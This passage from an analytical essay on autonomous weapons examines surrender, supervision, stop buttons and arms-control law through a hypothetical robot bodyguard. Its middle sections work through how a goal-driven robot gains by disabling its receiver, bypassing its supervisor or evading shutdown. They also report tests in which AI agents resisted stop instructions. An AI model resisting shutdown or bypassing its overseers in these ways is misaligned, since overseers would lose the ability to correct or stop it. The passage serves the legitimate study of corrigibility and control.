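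Feigned surrender is even harder to handle. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a war crime that makes the enemy less willing to accept the next surrender. If the bodyguard always holds fire when it detects raised hands, fighters will learn to raise their hands when it appears and pick up their rifles once it has gone. If its makers program it to ignore surrenders from people who have done this before, it may shoot someone who is now surrendering sincerely. It might also shoot someone who never tricked it, because it once mistook their stretching for a surrender.

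Even an honest surrender to a robot may not last, because the robot probably can't take prisoners. If no soldiers are nearby to take them, Sparrow thinks a person who has surrendered would be within his rights to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Once both sides know this, they may suspect that every surrender to a machine is a trick.

### How well soldiers recognise surrender

Soldiers also shoot people who are trying to surrender, and Sparrow admits that some are negligent or don't bother to check. He sets out three possible standards for a robot: as good as soldiers actually are in the field, as good as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and almost perfect. Someone who only wants fewer deaths should accept the lowest standard, because a robot that met it would be no worse than the soldiers it replaced. Someone who thinks each surrendering soldier has a right to reasonable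 care would demand at least the middle one. Sparrow doesn't choose between these views.

Sparrow separates weapons by how much can change after launch. A weapon on a "tight leash" has a short flight and a few targets that the operator can already see, so the operator can check for surrender before firing. A weapon on a "long leash" may search a wide area for hours, and nobody has checked whether the people it finds have surrendered. Sparrow is torn about long-leash weapons. The risk of hitting someone who has surrendered might be small enough to accept, but the law forbids ordering that there be no survivors, and it is unclear whether this also requires an attacker to keep surrender possible. The bodyguard's master walks beside it and might see a surrender that it misses, but if it runs ahead to hunt for enemies, it becomes more like a long-leash weapon.

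Wounds are often harder to recognise than surrender, because an unconscious man gives no signal. Even a badly wounded man remains a lawful target while he keeps shooting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* contrasts an infantryman in a trench, who can look and listen before he fires, with a fast-jet pilot who strafes a position several times and has almost no way of knowing whom his first pass disabled. The law judges each by the information reasonably available to him. Wood would apply the same test to machines, so the duty to spare the wounded would depend on a weapon's distance and sensors.

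A weapon with poor sensors isn't automatically illegal, but that doesn't make wounded people any safer from it. A robot that detects only heat and outline may be unable to tell a man lying unconscious from one lying in ambush. The army that sends it still has to decide whether the place and the mission justify that risk.

Umbrello and Wood propose a more generous rule in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (2021). The law also protects people who are "in the power" of the enemy. Umbrello and Wood argue that as machines become far more capable than soldiers, soldiers who face them will increasingly be in that position even before they surrender, and the machines should not attack them. Each type of weapon would need its own standard for deciding when this applies. The rule would suit a robot that guards an empty warehouse and can hardly be hurt.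 It would do less to restrain a robot bodyguard, because a rifleman who can't hurt the robot may still be able to kill the person it protects.

Retreat gives less protection than surrender, because a fighter who runs away may come back and is still a lawful target. The drones in Libya attacked retreating forces. The bodyguard robot, ordered to eliminate enemies, will chase a fleeing man, who may look much like a frightened civilian from behind.

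### The war ends

News of a ceasefire has to reach the robot by radio, over the same link that the enemy may be jamming. The robot also has to tell a real message from a fake, because otherwise the enemy could stop its attacks simply by announcing a false ceasefire.

Even a perfectly organised ceasefire takes effect late for weapons that nobody can recall. Suppose a crew launches a Harpy drone at ten in the morning and a ceasefire begins at noon. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is still searching at half past twelve. If a radar crew trusts the ceasefire and switches on its radar to guide a relief flight, the drone dives on it. Sparrow compares weapons left to act with little supervision to mines, which can explode long after someone has laid them, whether or not the victim is still fighting. He doesn't think the comparison settles the matter, because anti-tank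 mines and tethered sea mines remain legal.

### The supervisor with a stop button

A supervisor with a working link and a stop button may still not know when to stop a robot. This is less of a problem with older defensive systems, whose users are beside the weapon, can see when the situation changes and can switch it off, according to *Increasing Complexity* (2023) by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Their targets are also simple, mostly incoming projectiles. PAX worries that control becomes harder to maintain as weapons move around, cooperate in swarms and recognise more complicated targets. A supervisor ten kilometres away may see only what the robot's camera sends, and if the software mistakes a rake for a rifle, he may make the same mistake.

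A supervisor may also understand the situation less well than if he were doing the job himself. UNIDIR notes that aerospace research has found automation can increase people's workload while leaving them less aware of what is going on, so that they struggle to understand the machine just when they need to step in. Scharre gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Its speed sensors froze and the autopilot switched off. Within 11 seconds the pilots had recognised that they had lost their speed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally, but they then misread what it was doing and stalled it. They had minutes to respond, while a supervisor watching a rifle may have seconds. Scharre calls a stop button in such conditions an "illusion of control" and compares it to a steering wheel that an inattentive passenger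 could grab at motorway speed.

Even supervisors with enough time and a clear picture may defer to the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 did so partly because the Army had trained them to trust the system. Experience can teach the same habit. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 attacks, and ten of the people it has marked are civilians. A supervisor who judges nine cases in ten correctly will stop nine of the ten attacks on civilians, but he will also wrongly stop 99 of the other 990. Eleven out of 12 of his stops are therefore mistakes, and after a few weeks of complaints from his commander he may well give up intervening.

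The army then moves the robot to the town where about half of the people it marks are civilians. If the same supervisor had not already learned to trust the robot, he would now rightly stop about 459 out of 1,000 proposed attacks and wrongly stop about 49, so about nine in ten of his stops would be right.

Even before the move, deferring was the better choice only if a needless stop would do serious harm. It can for a Patriot crew, because a missile may get through. For a bodyguard watching a man with a rake 50 metres away, a stop may only mean taking a second look, and saving nine lives is worth 99 second looks. All of this assumes that the robot has no reason to keep its supervisor away from the button.

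## Would a robot have a reason to resist being switched off?

A robot would have a reason to stop its supervisor from switching it off if it could plan ahead and a shutdown would lower its score. Machines with a broken part, like the gun at Lohatla, or no receiver, like the Harpy, can't stop, but they don't act to prevent a shutdown. A planner is software that predicts the results of different actions and picks the one with the highest expected score. If engineers gave the Harpy a radio that accepted a recall, it would break off its attack when told, whereas a planner might disable the radio.

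### The score it would lose

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot can have a reason to resist being switched off without fearing death or being instructed to survive. He was speaking at a 2008 conference where Ronald Arkin had just discussed the ethics of military robots. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a robot built only to play chess. It plays no more games once somebody turns it off, so by its own scoring a shutdown is one of the worst things that can happen. The paper behind the talk, *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), adds that tendencies like resisting shutdown will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

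Suppose the bodyguard's score is the number of enemies it eliminates, and it eliminates an average of one an hour during a ten-hour night. Its supervisor has a 30% chance of switching it off after the first hour. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3 enemies. If it spends the first hour disabling its receiver, its expected total is nine, so it disables the receiver. The supervisor may want to stop it because the "enemies" are farmers, but that doesn't affect the calculation, just as the people at the bus stop didn't affect the robot's choice of shot.

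In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. They note that it is easy to program a simple machine to stop at the press of a button. This becomes harder when the machine can consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building other machines that have no button. Penalties for each of these would only give it a reason to look for a method that the penalties don't cover.

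The argument is weaker for a machine with more than one goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a machine might also give weight to what people want, which could outweigh the value of staying on. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An order to stop is also evidence that something is going badly wrong, so a machine that gives weight to the harm should revise its plans. Neither point applies to a bodyguard whose score counts only enemies. Thorstad is also arguing against a stronger claim, that machines would resist shutdown even while causing a catastrophe for all humanity.

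Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which suggests that a trained machine will probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that the machine values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, and that it is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad finds the second assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reply for models with broad training, but a weapon trained mainly to destroy targets would have learned much less about when to stop.

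### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with three options. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. The robot's score is the value of the result to the human, which the robot doesn't know for certain.

Suppose the bodyguard has found a possible target who is an enemy with probability 0.8 and a civilian with probability 0.2. Killing an enemy is worth +10 and killing a civilian −50. Firing at once is then worth

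0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2,

and switching off is worth 0. A perfect supervisor would allow the shot if the target is an enemy and block it if the target is a civilian, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = +8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot does best by leaving a perfectly rational human supervisor in control, however confident the robot is, provided it considers both a good and a bad result possible.

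Now suppose the makers give civilians a value of zero, as the order to "eliminate enemies" does. Firing at once is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as waiting for a perfect supervisor. If the supervisor wrongly blocks 5% of the shots at enemies, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 = 7.6.

| The robot's choice | Value if a civilian counts as −50 | Value if a civilian counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire without asking | −2 | 8 |
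| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect supervisor | 8 | 8 |
| Wait for a supervisor who wrongly blocks 5% of enemies | 7.6 | 7.6 |

When civilians have zero weight in the robot's score, it gains 0.4 by bypassing this supervisor. The robot is as unsure as before about who the target is, but no result now counts as worse than doing nothing, so a veto can never raise its score and a mistaken veto lowers it.

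### When the model's assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that the robot's score reflects what people value, and giving civilians a value of zero violates that assumption. The supervisor can be far from perfect. If civilians count as −50 and the supervisor misjudges one case in ten in either direction, waiting is worth 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. Waiting remains the best choice until the supervisor is wrong about 44% of the time.

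This depends on the robot having the right probabilities. Suppose its makers tested it in a place full of fighters, so it is 99% sure that anyone it marks is an enemy. It calculates that firing is worth 9.4 and waiting for the same supervisor about 8.9, so it fires without asking. If it is in the town where only about half of the people it marks are fighters, each shot is worth −20 on average, while waiting would have been worth +2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct.

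They also accept that a machine should sometimes ignore its user. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But a bodyguard robot that is overconfident in its own judgment would also ignore a competent supervisor.

The human's decision also has to depend on what the shot is worth. If the robot were switched off at random, as by a lightning strike, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options. When an enemy fakes stop commands, shutdowns depend somewhat less on what the shot is worth, so the robot has less reason to keep its receiver working.

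The model covers a single decision and includes no penalty for waiting, although a real enemy might escape or shoot in the meantime. It also assumes that the robot can learn what a shot is worth only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide whether to go ahead.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

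At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story that seemed to confirm these fears. In it, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. When the operator kept refusing, the drone killed him. After its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower through which the operator gave it orders.

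No such simulation had taken place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton later told the Society he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running one. The Society added his correction to its website on 2 June, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton still said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible.

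The story therefore illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. The tower fits Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties, because the drone finds a method that its trainers had not penalised. But the plot makes sense only for some designs. If the drone needs a "yes" before each attack, killing the operator leaves nobody to give one. The drone gains only if it may attack whenever it doesn't receive a "no", or if it can change its own rules. The War Zone also asks why the designers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces instead of making them impossible.

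### Today's weapons are not planners of this kind

Weapons known to be in service, such as Phalanx, the Harpy and the Molniya, use classifiers and guidance systems. None is known to predict what its operator will do or what would happen if it disabled its own off switch.

That could change as armies adopt general AI agents, programs that take an instruction in ordinary language, break it into steps and carry them out with software tools. An agent in charge of a group of drones might control their radio links, their mission settings and the reports that its supervisor reads. It could then do several things that Soares and colleagues list, such as disabling the shutdown code or misleading the people who might use it. In tests in 2025 and 2026, AI agents sometimes acted against an instruction to stop. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), seven recent models obeyed most such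 instructions, but none complied in every scenario.

Thorstad's objection applies better to these agents than to the bodyguard, because they are trained to do far more than destroy targets, and their training can include following human instructions. An army could weaken that tendency by training an agent further on military tasks and rewarding it only for destroying targets.

Resistance might also arise without planning. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that software that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid or seek interruptions if it is interrupted repeatedly. Orseau and Armstrong found that only some learning methods can be made safe against this.

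### Making the robot unsure of its goal

The off-switch game suggests building a robot that is unsure what people want and treats an order to stop as information about their wishes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's judgement is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is somewhat uncertain about what the human wants.

Soares and colleagues object that the designers can get the uncertainty wrong too. They imagine a machine that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but has to find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Similarly, a robot bodyguard might be unsure who its master's enemies are but certain that only enemies count. It would still gain by bypassing the supervisor who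 blocks 5% of its shots at them.

Uncertainty also makes a robot less useful. A very unsure robot bodyguard will wait for permission even when the threat is obvious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. An army that wants a fast weapon would therefore be tempted to make it more certain.

### Making it indifferent to shutdown

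A designer could instead compensate the robot for the score it loses when someone switches it off. In the ten-hour night, the bodyguard would receive nine points if its supervisor stopped it after the first hour. It would then expect ten points if it left the switch alone and nine if it disabled the receiver, so it would have no reason to tamper. Too little compensation would still leave the robot a reason to resist, while too much would give it a reason to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues warn that an overcompensated robot might do harm on purpose to make people press the button.

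Even a robot that is compensated exactly the right amount for being switched off won't give up anything to keep the shutdown working in other machines. If it writes the software for another gun, it has no reason to spend even a second making that gun obey a stop command.

A robot that is compensated for being switched off can also gain by having itself switched off whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues give the example of a machine that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its off button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10. The compensation equals the score the machine expects when nobody presses the button. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the machine is compensated with 10 on tails.

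*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends making shutdown the machine's goal and argues that the risk of manipulation is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest. But *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) acknowledges that a machine with shutdown as its top goal might neglect its task. It might instead postpone the shutdown if earlier training had taught it to complete every objective.

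Thorstad describes another version, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained software to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a simple game where it collects coins on a grid, the software chooses at random between a run of two steps and one of five, even if the longer run would yield far more coins. Thorstad thinks this gives up a lot for safety. A robot bodyguard could lose even more, because it might not take cover from enemy fire if it had no preference about how long it lasts.

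### Giving it a task that expires

A robot has a reason to resist being switched off only if it has something left to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) limits its argument to goals that require the machine to keep operating, and notes that a machine that gives more weight to future rewards will sacrifice more to avoid shutdown. This suggests giving a robot short tasks and no reward for anything that happens after they end.

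On a four-hour night instead of a ten-hour one, the bodyguard expects 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1 enemies if it leaves the switch alone and 3 if it spends the first hour disabling the receiver, so it has no reason to tamper. On a five-hour night, the figures are 3.8 and 4, so it does better by tampering. If tampering takes only six minutes, it does better by tampering even on a two-hour mission, where it expects 1.9 enemies instead of 1.7. A short task therefore removes the reason to tamper only if tampering is slow or difficult.

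A robot can also start something that continues without it. If a bodyguard robot's task ends at midnight but its score counts everyone who dies before dawn, it could have a reason to lay mines at 11:45. Counting only deaths before midnight would remove that reason, but a deadline doesn't suit an order to protect its master well. He would lose his guard if the task expired during an attack, so he will want the time limit extended.

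*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to prove that no single score can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for a safe shutdown across a broad class of situations. *The Law of Stop* concludes from such results that if designers can't guarantee a stop from inside the machine, they need limits that work even if the machine doesn't comply.

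## How can it be made to stop, and what do the rules require?

A robot stops when its battery dies, regardless of what its software has calculated. Most other ways of stopping one depend on something less reliable, such as a clock, a position reading, a radio link or an attentive person. Treaties and military rules already require some of these safeguards for particular weapons, but few of the rules would apply to the bodyguard.

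### A limit on time

If the bodyguard carries out wrongful engagements at a constant average rate of 0.02 an hour, or one every 50 hours, the chance of at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.02t), where e is about 2.718.

| Length of mission | Chance of at least one wrongful engagement |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% |
| 2.5 hours | 5% |
| 12 hours | 21% |
| 24 hours | 38% |
| 48 hours | 62% |

An army that accepts a 5% risk can therefore let this robot run for about two and a half hours. But the limit doesn't make any single hour safer, so the risk is again 62% if the army sends out 48 such robots for an hour each, or the same robot on 48 one-hour missions.

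Short missions help more if somebody checks the robot's recordings between them. Suppose that nine robots in ten never attack wrongly and the tenth does so once every five hours, which gives the same average. Over 48 hours, the faulty robot would make nearly ten wrongful attacks. If an officer reviewed every hour's recording and withdrew the robot after its first mistake, it would make about one. The officer would have to recognise the mistake, though, and on a poor recording a dead man with a rake may look like a dead fighter.

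Timers also fail. If one timer in 100 fails to stop the robot, and the robot then runs for 48 hours instead of one, the risk on a one-hour mission rises from 2.0% to 2.6%. A second timer brings the risk back to about 2.0% if the two fail independently, but they might fail together if both get the time from the same satellite signal. An enemy who learns the time limit can also wait for it to pass.

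### Limits on place and on targets

Halving the robot's patrol radius cuts its patrol area to a quarter. If civilians are spread evenly across that area and the number of mistakes depends on how many of them the robot meets, the 48-hour risk falls from 62% to 21%.

To stay inside a boundary, the robot has to calculate its position, and an enemy who transmits false satellite signals can shift the result by several streets. Its bullets can also fly kilometres past the boundary. If the robot is a bodyguard, the boundary has to move with the person it protects, even into a crowded market.

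A designer could instead restrict the robot to attacking objects, so that it could shoot down a drone diving at its master but would never deliberately fire at a person. This would make the robot much safer for passers-by, but it could not be used against a gunman. The restriction also does little to protect people inside or beside an object that the robot attacks. The Patriots in Iraq were there to shoot down missiles, but they killed three airmen. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia was probably heading for propane tanks.

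### When nobody is in contact

An army can't recall a robot that nobody is watching, even with excellent radios. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's AI weapons and tools. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300, so the survey is weak evidence of how common this uncertainty is.

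A robot can also hold fire by default when it loses contact. For example, the operator's console might send a signal every second, and the robot might stop shooting after a chosen number in a row fail to arrive. If one signal in ten gets lost at random and the robot stops after two missing signals, it will stop needlessly about every two minutes. If it waits for five, it will do so only about once every 31 hours, but a robot that fires once a second could fire five more shots after the link has really failed. In practice, signals tend to disappear in bursts, for instance when the robot walks behind a building, so either setting would cause more needless stops than this.

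If a robot stops fighting when it loses its radio link, an enemy can stop it with a jammer, as Ukrainian soldiers do with Russian drones. An assassin could carry a jammer in a rucksack and walk past the robot to kill its master. The master therefore has reason to prefer a robot that keeps fighting without a link.

A designer could reduce this drawback by giving each function its own rule for a lost link. The robot might stop searching for enemies and stop firing at people, but continue to shoot down drones and stand between its master and anyone who approaches. The enemy would gain less from jamming, since the robot can protect its master without hunting anyone. The master would still be more exposed to a gunman, and he or his commander would have to accept that risk before the mission.

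### A person who confirms each attack

If the robot needs a person's approval before every attack, losing the link stops its attacks automatically. But the person needs time to look at each proposed attack. If fifty robots each propose ten attacks an hour, a single operator has to make 500 decisions an hour, with 7.2 seconds for each. If a careful look takes 20 seconds, the unit needs three operators who never take a break. A single operator may end up approving nearly everything.

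The operator also needs information that the robot lacks. NDTV reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check might have raised the alarm before the strike on Minab if the map marked the building as a school. It would not help identify what a person is carrying, such as a rake.

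### The rules for mines and torpedoes

For more than a century, states have required some weapons to become harmless on their own. The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed.

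If the rule for drifting mines applied to the bodyguard, the robot would have to become harmless within an hour of its operator losing contact. At 0.02 wrongful engagements an hour, the risk of one in that time is about 2%. The rule for anchored mines resembles a limit on area. Engineers can test both limits without checking whether the weapon recognises civilians, which is a large advantage over most requirements for autonomous weapons.

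*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also covers only mines that explode on contact, which leaves out modern mines triggered by things such as a ship's magnetic field. Still, the history concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their established practice.

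The corresponding treaty for land mines is the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*. Its technical annex sets the requirements for self-destruction and self-deactivation, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

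The limits usually cited apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. The second limit depends on a backup, such as a battery that runs down, which serves the same purpose as the robot's second timer. Unlike the US directive on autonomous weapons, the mine rules set a maximum failure rate.

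Thirty days would be far too long for the bodyguard robot because, unlike a mine, it goes looking for people. At 0.02 wrongful engagements an hour, it would carry out about 14 in a month. Neither treaty covers it anyway, since it is not a mine or a torpedo.

### Who cancels an attack when nobody is watching?

The law of armed conflict has a more general rule on stopping. Under Article 57(2)(b) of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack must be "cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that

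- the target is not a military one,
- the target has special protection, as a hospital or a wounded soldier does, or
- the attack may be expected to cause excessive incidental harm.

The article doesn't specify who must cancel an attack. For an air strike, it could be the pilot, the controller or the commander, whoever learns of the problem and can still act. After a crew launches a Harpy, nobody can learn of a problem in time or stop the attack. The drone may dive on a radar beside a school that has just filled with refugees, and its crew will find out afterwards, if at all.

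On a lenient reading, the crew has broken no rule, because nothing became apparent to anyone who could have stopped the attack. Armies already fire artillery shells that they cannot recall, but a shell might be in the air for 40 seconds, and a Harpy can search for more than 200 times as long, so much more can change before it strikes. The lenient reading also gives an army a reason to choose drones without a video link, because only a crew with a link would have to call off the attack when a bus appears.

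On a stricter reading, the crew's duty starts before launch, because Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. A crew that knows it won't be able to cancel an attack should therefore choose a shorter search, an emptier area or, where one is available and would do the job, a weapon that can be recalled. This seems the better reading, because otherwise an army could escape the duty to cancel by buying weapons that can't be recalled. It still doesn't require every weapon to have a recall, since "feasible" allows for military needs such as radio silence.

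The machine could cancel some attacks itself. If its makers have trained it to recognise a bus, it can turn away when one appears, and the passengers are as safe as if a person had called off the attack. But it can respond only to changes its makers foresaw. It is also unclear whether something has "become apparent" when a camera has recorded it but no person has seen it. The United States has signed but not ratified the Protocol, and relies mainly on its own directive for detailed rules on autonomous weapons.

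### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. If its link to the operator is down, it can't get that input and has to stop. But the rule allows a robot to keep fighting without a link as long as it stays within its time frame and area.

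The directive sets no fixed limit in hours or kilometres. If a commander intends the bodyguard to patrol a town for 48 hours, the robot can comply with the directive and still have a 62% risk of a wrongful engagement. The rule only stops a robot from going beyond its orders. To prevent careless orders, the Department relies on the law of war and a general duty to use the weapon with appropriate care.

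Three senior officials would also have to approve the bodyguard before formal development and again before the military fielded it. They have to verify, among other things, that it has the limits on time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Quick reprogramming matters a great deal when every robot in a fleet has the same flaw. Supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks are exempt from this review if they select only objects as targets.

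The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The limits on time and area, which appear in a separate part of the directive, would still apply, but the army could field the robot before senior officials had checked that they work. Congress has added a section on notification of such waivers to the 2026 defence act, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

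### American policy in 2026

A new directive may soon replace the current one. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and ordered a review every year after that. No new text seems to have appeared by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy has never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives some idea of what the revision should contain. It calls for AI systems that people can control, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That would favour a robot with a working recall and an attentive operator. But the memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, and it criticises earlier administrations for slowing adoption with bureaucracy.

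It also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American troops depend. The purpose is reasonable, because soldiers shouldn't lose their equipment mid-battle over a contract dispute. But if the bodyguard's manufacturer discovered that the robots mistake crutches for rifles, it couldn't switch off the whole fleet itself and would have to persuade the Pentagon to do it.

The Pentagon had been in such a dispute a few months earlier. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said it refused because the technology isn't reliable enough yet.

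The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, says that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. The passage is in a chapter about the future, and a targeting doctrine doesn't exempt a weapon from the directive.

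The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Its planners want large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons.

### The talks in Geneva

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to continue talks on autonomous weapons for two more years. A group of government experts is to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

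Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. They wanted to begin immediately because, as Brazil's ambassador put it, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

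These states would still have to agree on what human control means. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while NATO speaks of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An army could argue that it had exercised appropriate judgment over the bodyguard by choosing the town and the hour. Meaningful control might require a person who can understand each attack and stop it. The mine treaties include numbers that engineers can test, but neither of these phrases comes with one.

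The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. It argues that a bullet follows a predictable path and an autonomous weapon may not, and that people should never leave life-and-death decisions to machines. The treaty would ban the bodyguard but could allow a ship's gun that fires only at missiles. Tight limits on time and area would partly address the worry about unpredictability, but not the moral objection, which would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake.

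The United States and Russia both want more freedom to develop such weapons, the Associated Press reports, and campaigners accuse them of blocking stronger language. Some American military leaders have said they may have to build autonomous weapons if competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. In earlier talks, the two countries argued that the existing law of war is enough and that more precise weapons could spare civilians.

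Combat robots may turn out to be more precise than soldiers, but no army has published a comparison that would support this claim. The argument from existing law is stronger, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind anyone who sends out a robot. It is weakest on stopping an attack, because Article 57 leaves it unclear who must cancel one when nobody is in contact with the robot. The United States and Russia have already accepted binding rules on self-deactivation for at least one kind of weapon by joining the amended mines protocol.

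The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. States that found the 1996 mines protocol too weak went outside the convention and agreed on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines the following year. The United States and Russia never joined the ban. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same if the parties reach no agreement in the next two years, though their treaty would not bind countries that stayed out.

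## What separates accidental from intended harm?

Governments limit where and for how long a weapon may operate, mainly to prevent accidents. But people use "accident" for several kinds of killing, which differ in what somebody wanted, expected or could have found out.

### Five ways to kill a bystander

Suppose the bodyguard robot shoots a woman at a market. Her death could come about in at least five ways.

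| Case | What happens | What the people behind the robot thought |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians are the target | The master sets the target profile to "anyone at the market" to frighten the town | He wanted people like her dead |
| The death is foreseen but not sought | The robot shoots at a sniper, and the bullet goes on through a crowded stall | The commander expected a death there and would have been glad to avoid it |
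| The risk is known and ignored | The robot shoots her because she is carrying a broom in fog | The commander had read that it mistakes tools for rifles in fog, and sent it anyway |
| The robot mistakes her for a fighter | The software labels her umbrella a rifle | Nobody had reason to expect this error |
| The robot malfunctions | A part in its arm breaks and it fires sideways | Nobody chose to fire in that direction |

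If nobody was targeting civilians, officials could call any such death an accident. Even careful definitions blur the differences between these deaths. UNIDIR defines an accident with an autonomous weapon as a failure that leads to unintended harm, then restates this as any event in which the weapon harms people "to which harm was not intended". The death of the woman behind the sniper fits only the second wording, because the robot worked as designed.

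The differences matter because each death could have been prevented in a different way. The commander who expected a death at the stall could have held fire, and he could not truthfully say afterwards that he had made a mistake. Better software might have recognised the umbrella, but only a mechanic could have prevented the shot from the broken arm.

Some deaths belong in two rows of the table, because a commander can recklessly ignore the risk that a machine will misidentify a target or malfunction. After the accident at Lohatla, inspectors found broken pins in other guns of the same type. If an officer had then fired one of those guns without repairing it, a second accident would have had the same mechanical cause, but the officer would have been far more to blame.

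### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the traditional way to separate deliberate killing from killing as a side effect. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker if he means only to save his own life. In its modern form, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if

- the act isn't wrong in itself,
- the person aims only at the good effect,
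- the bad effect isn't the means to the good one, and
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

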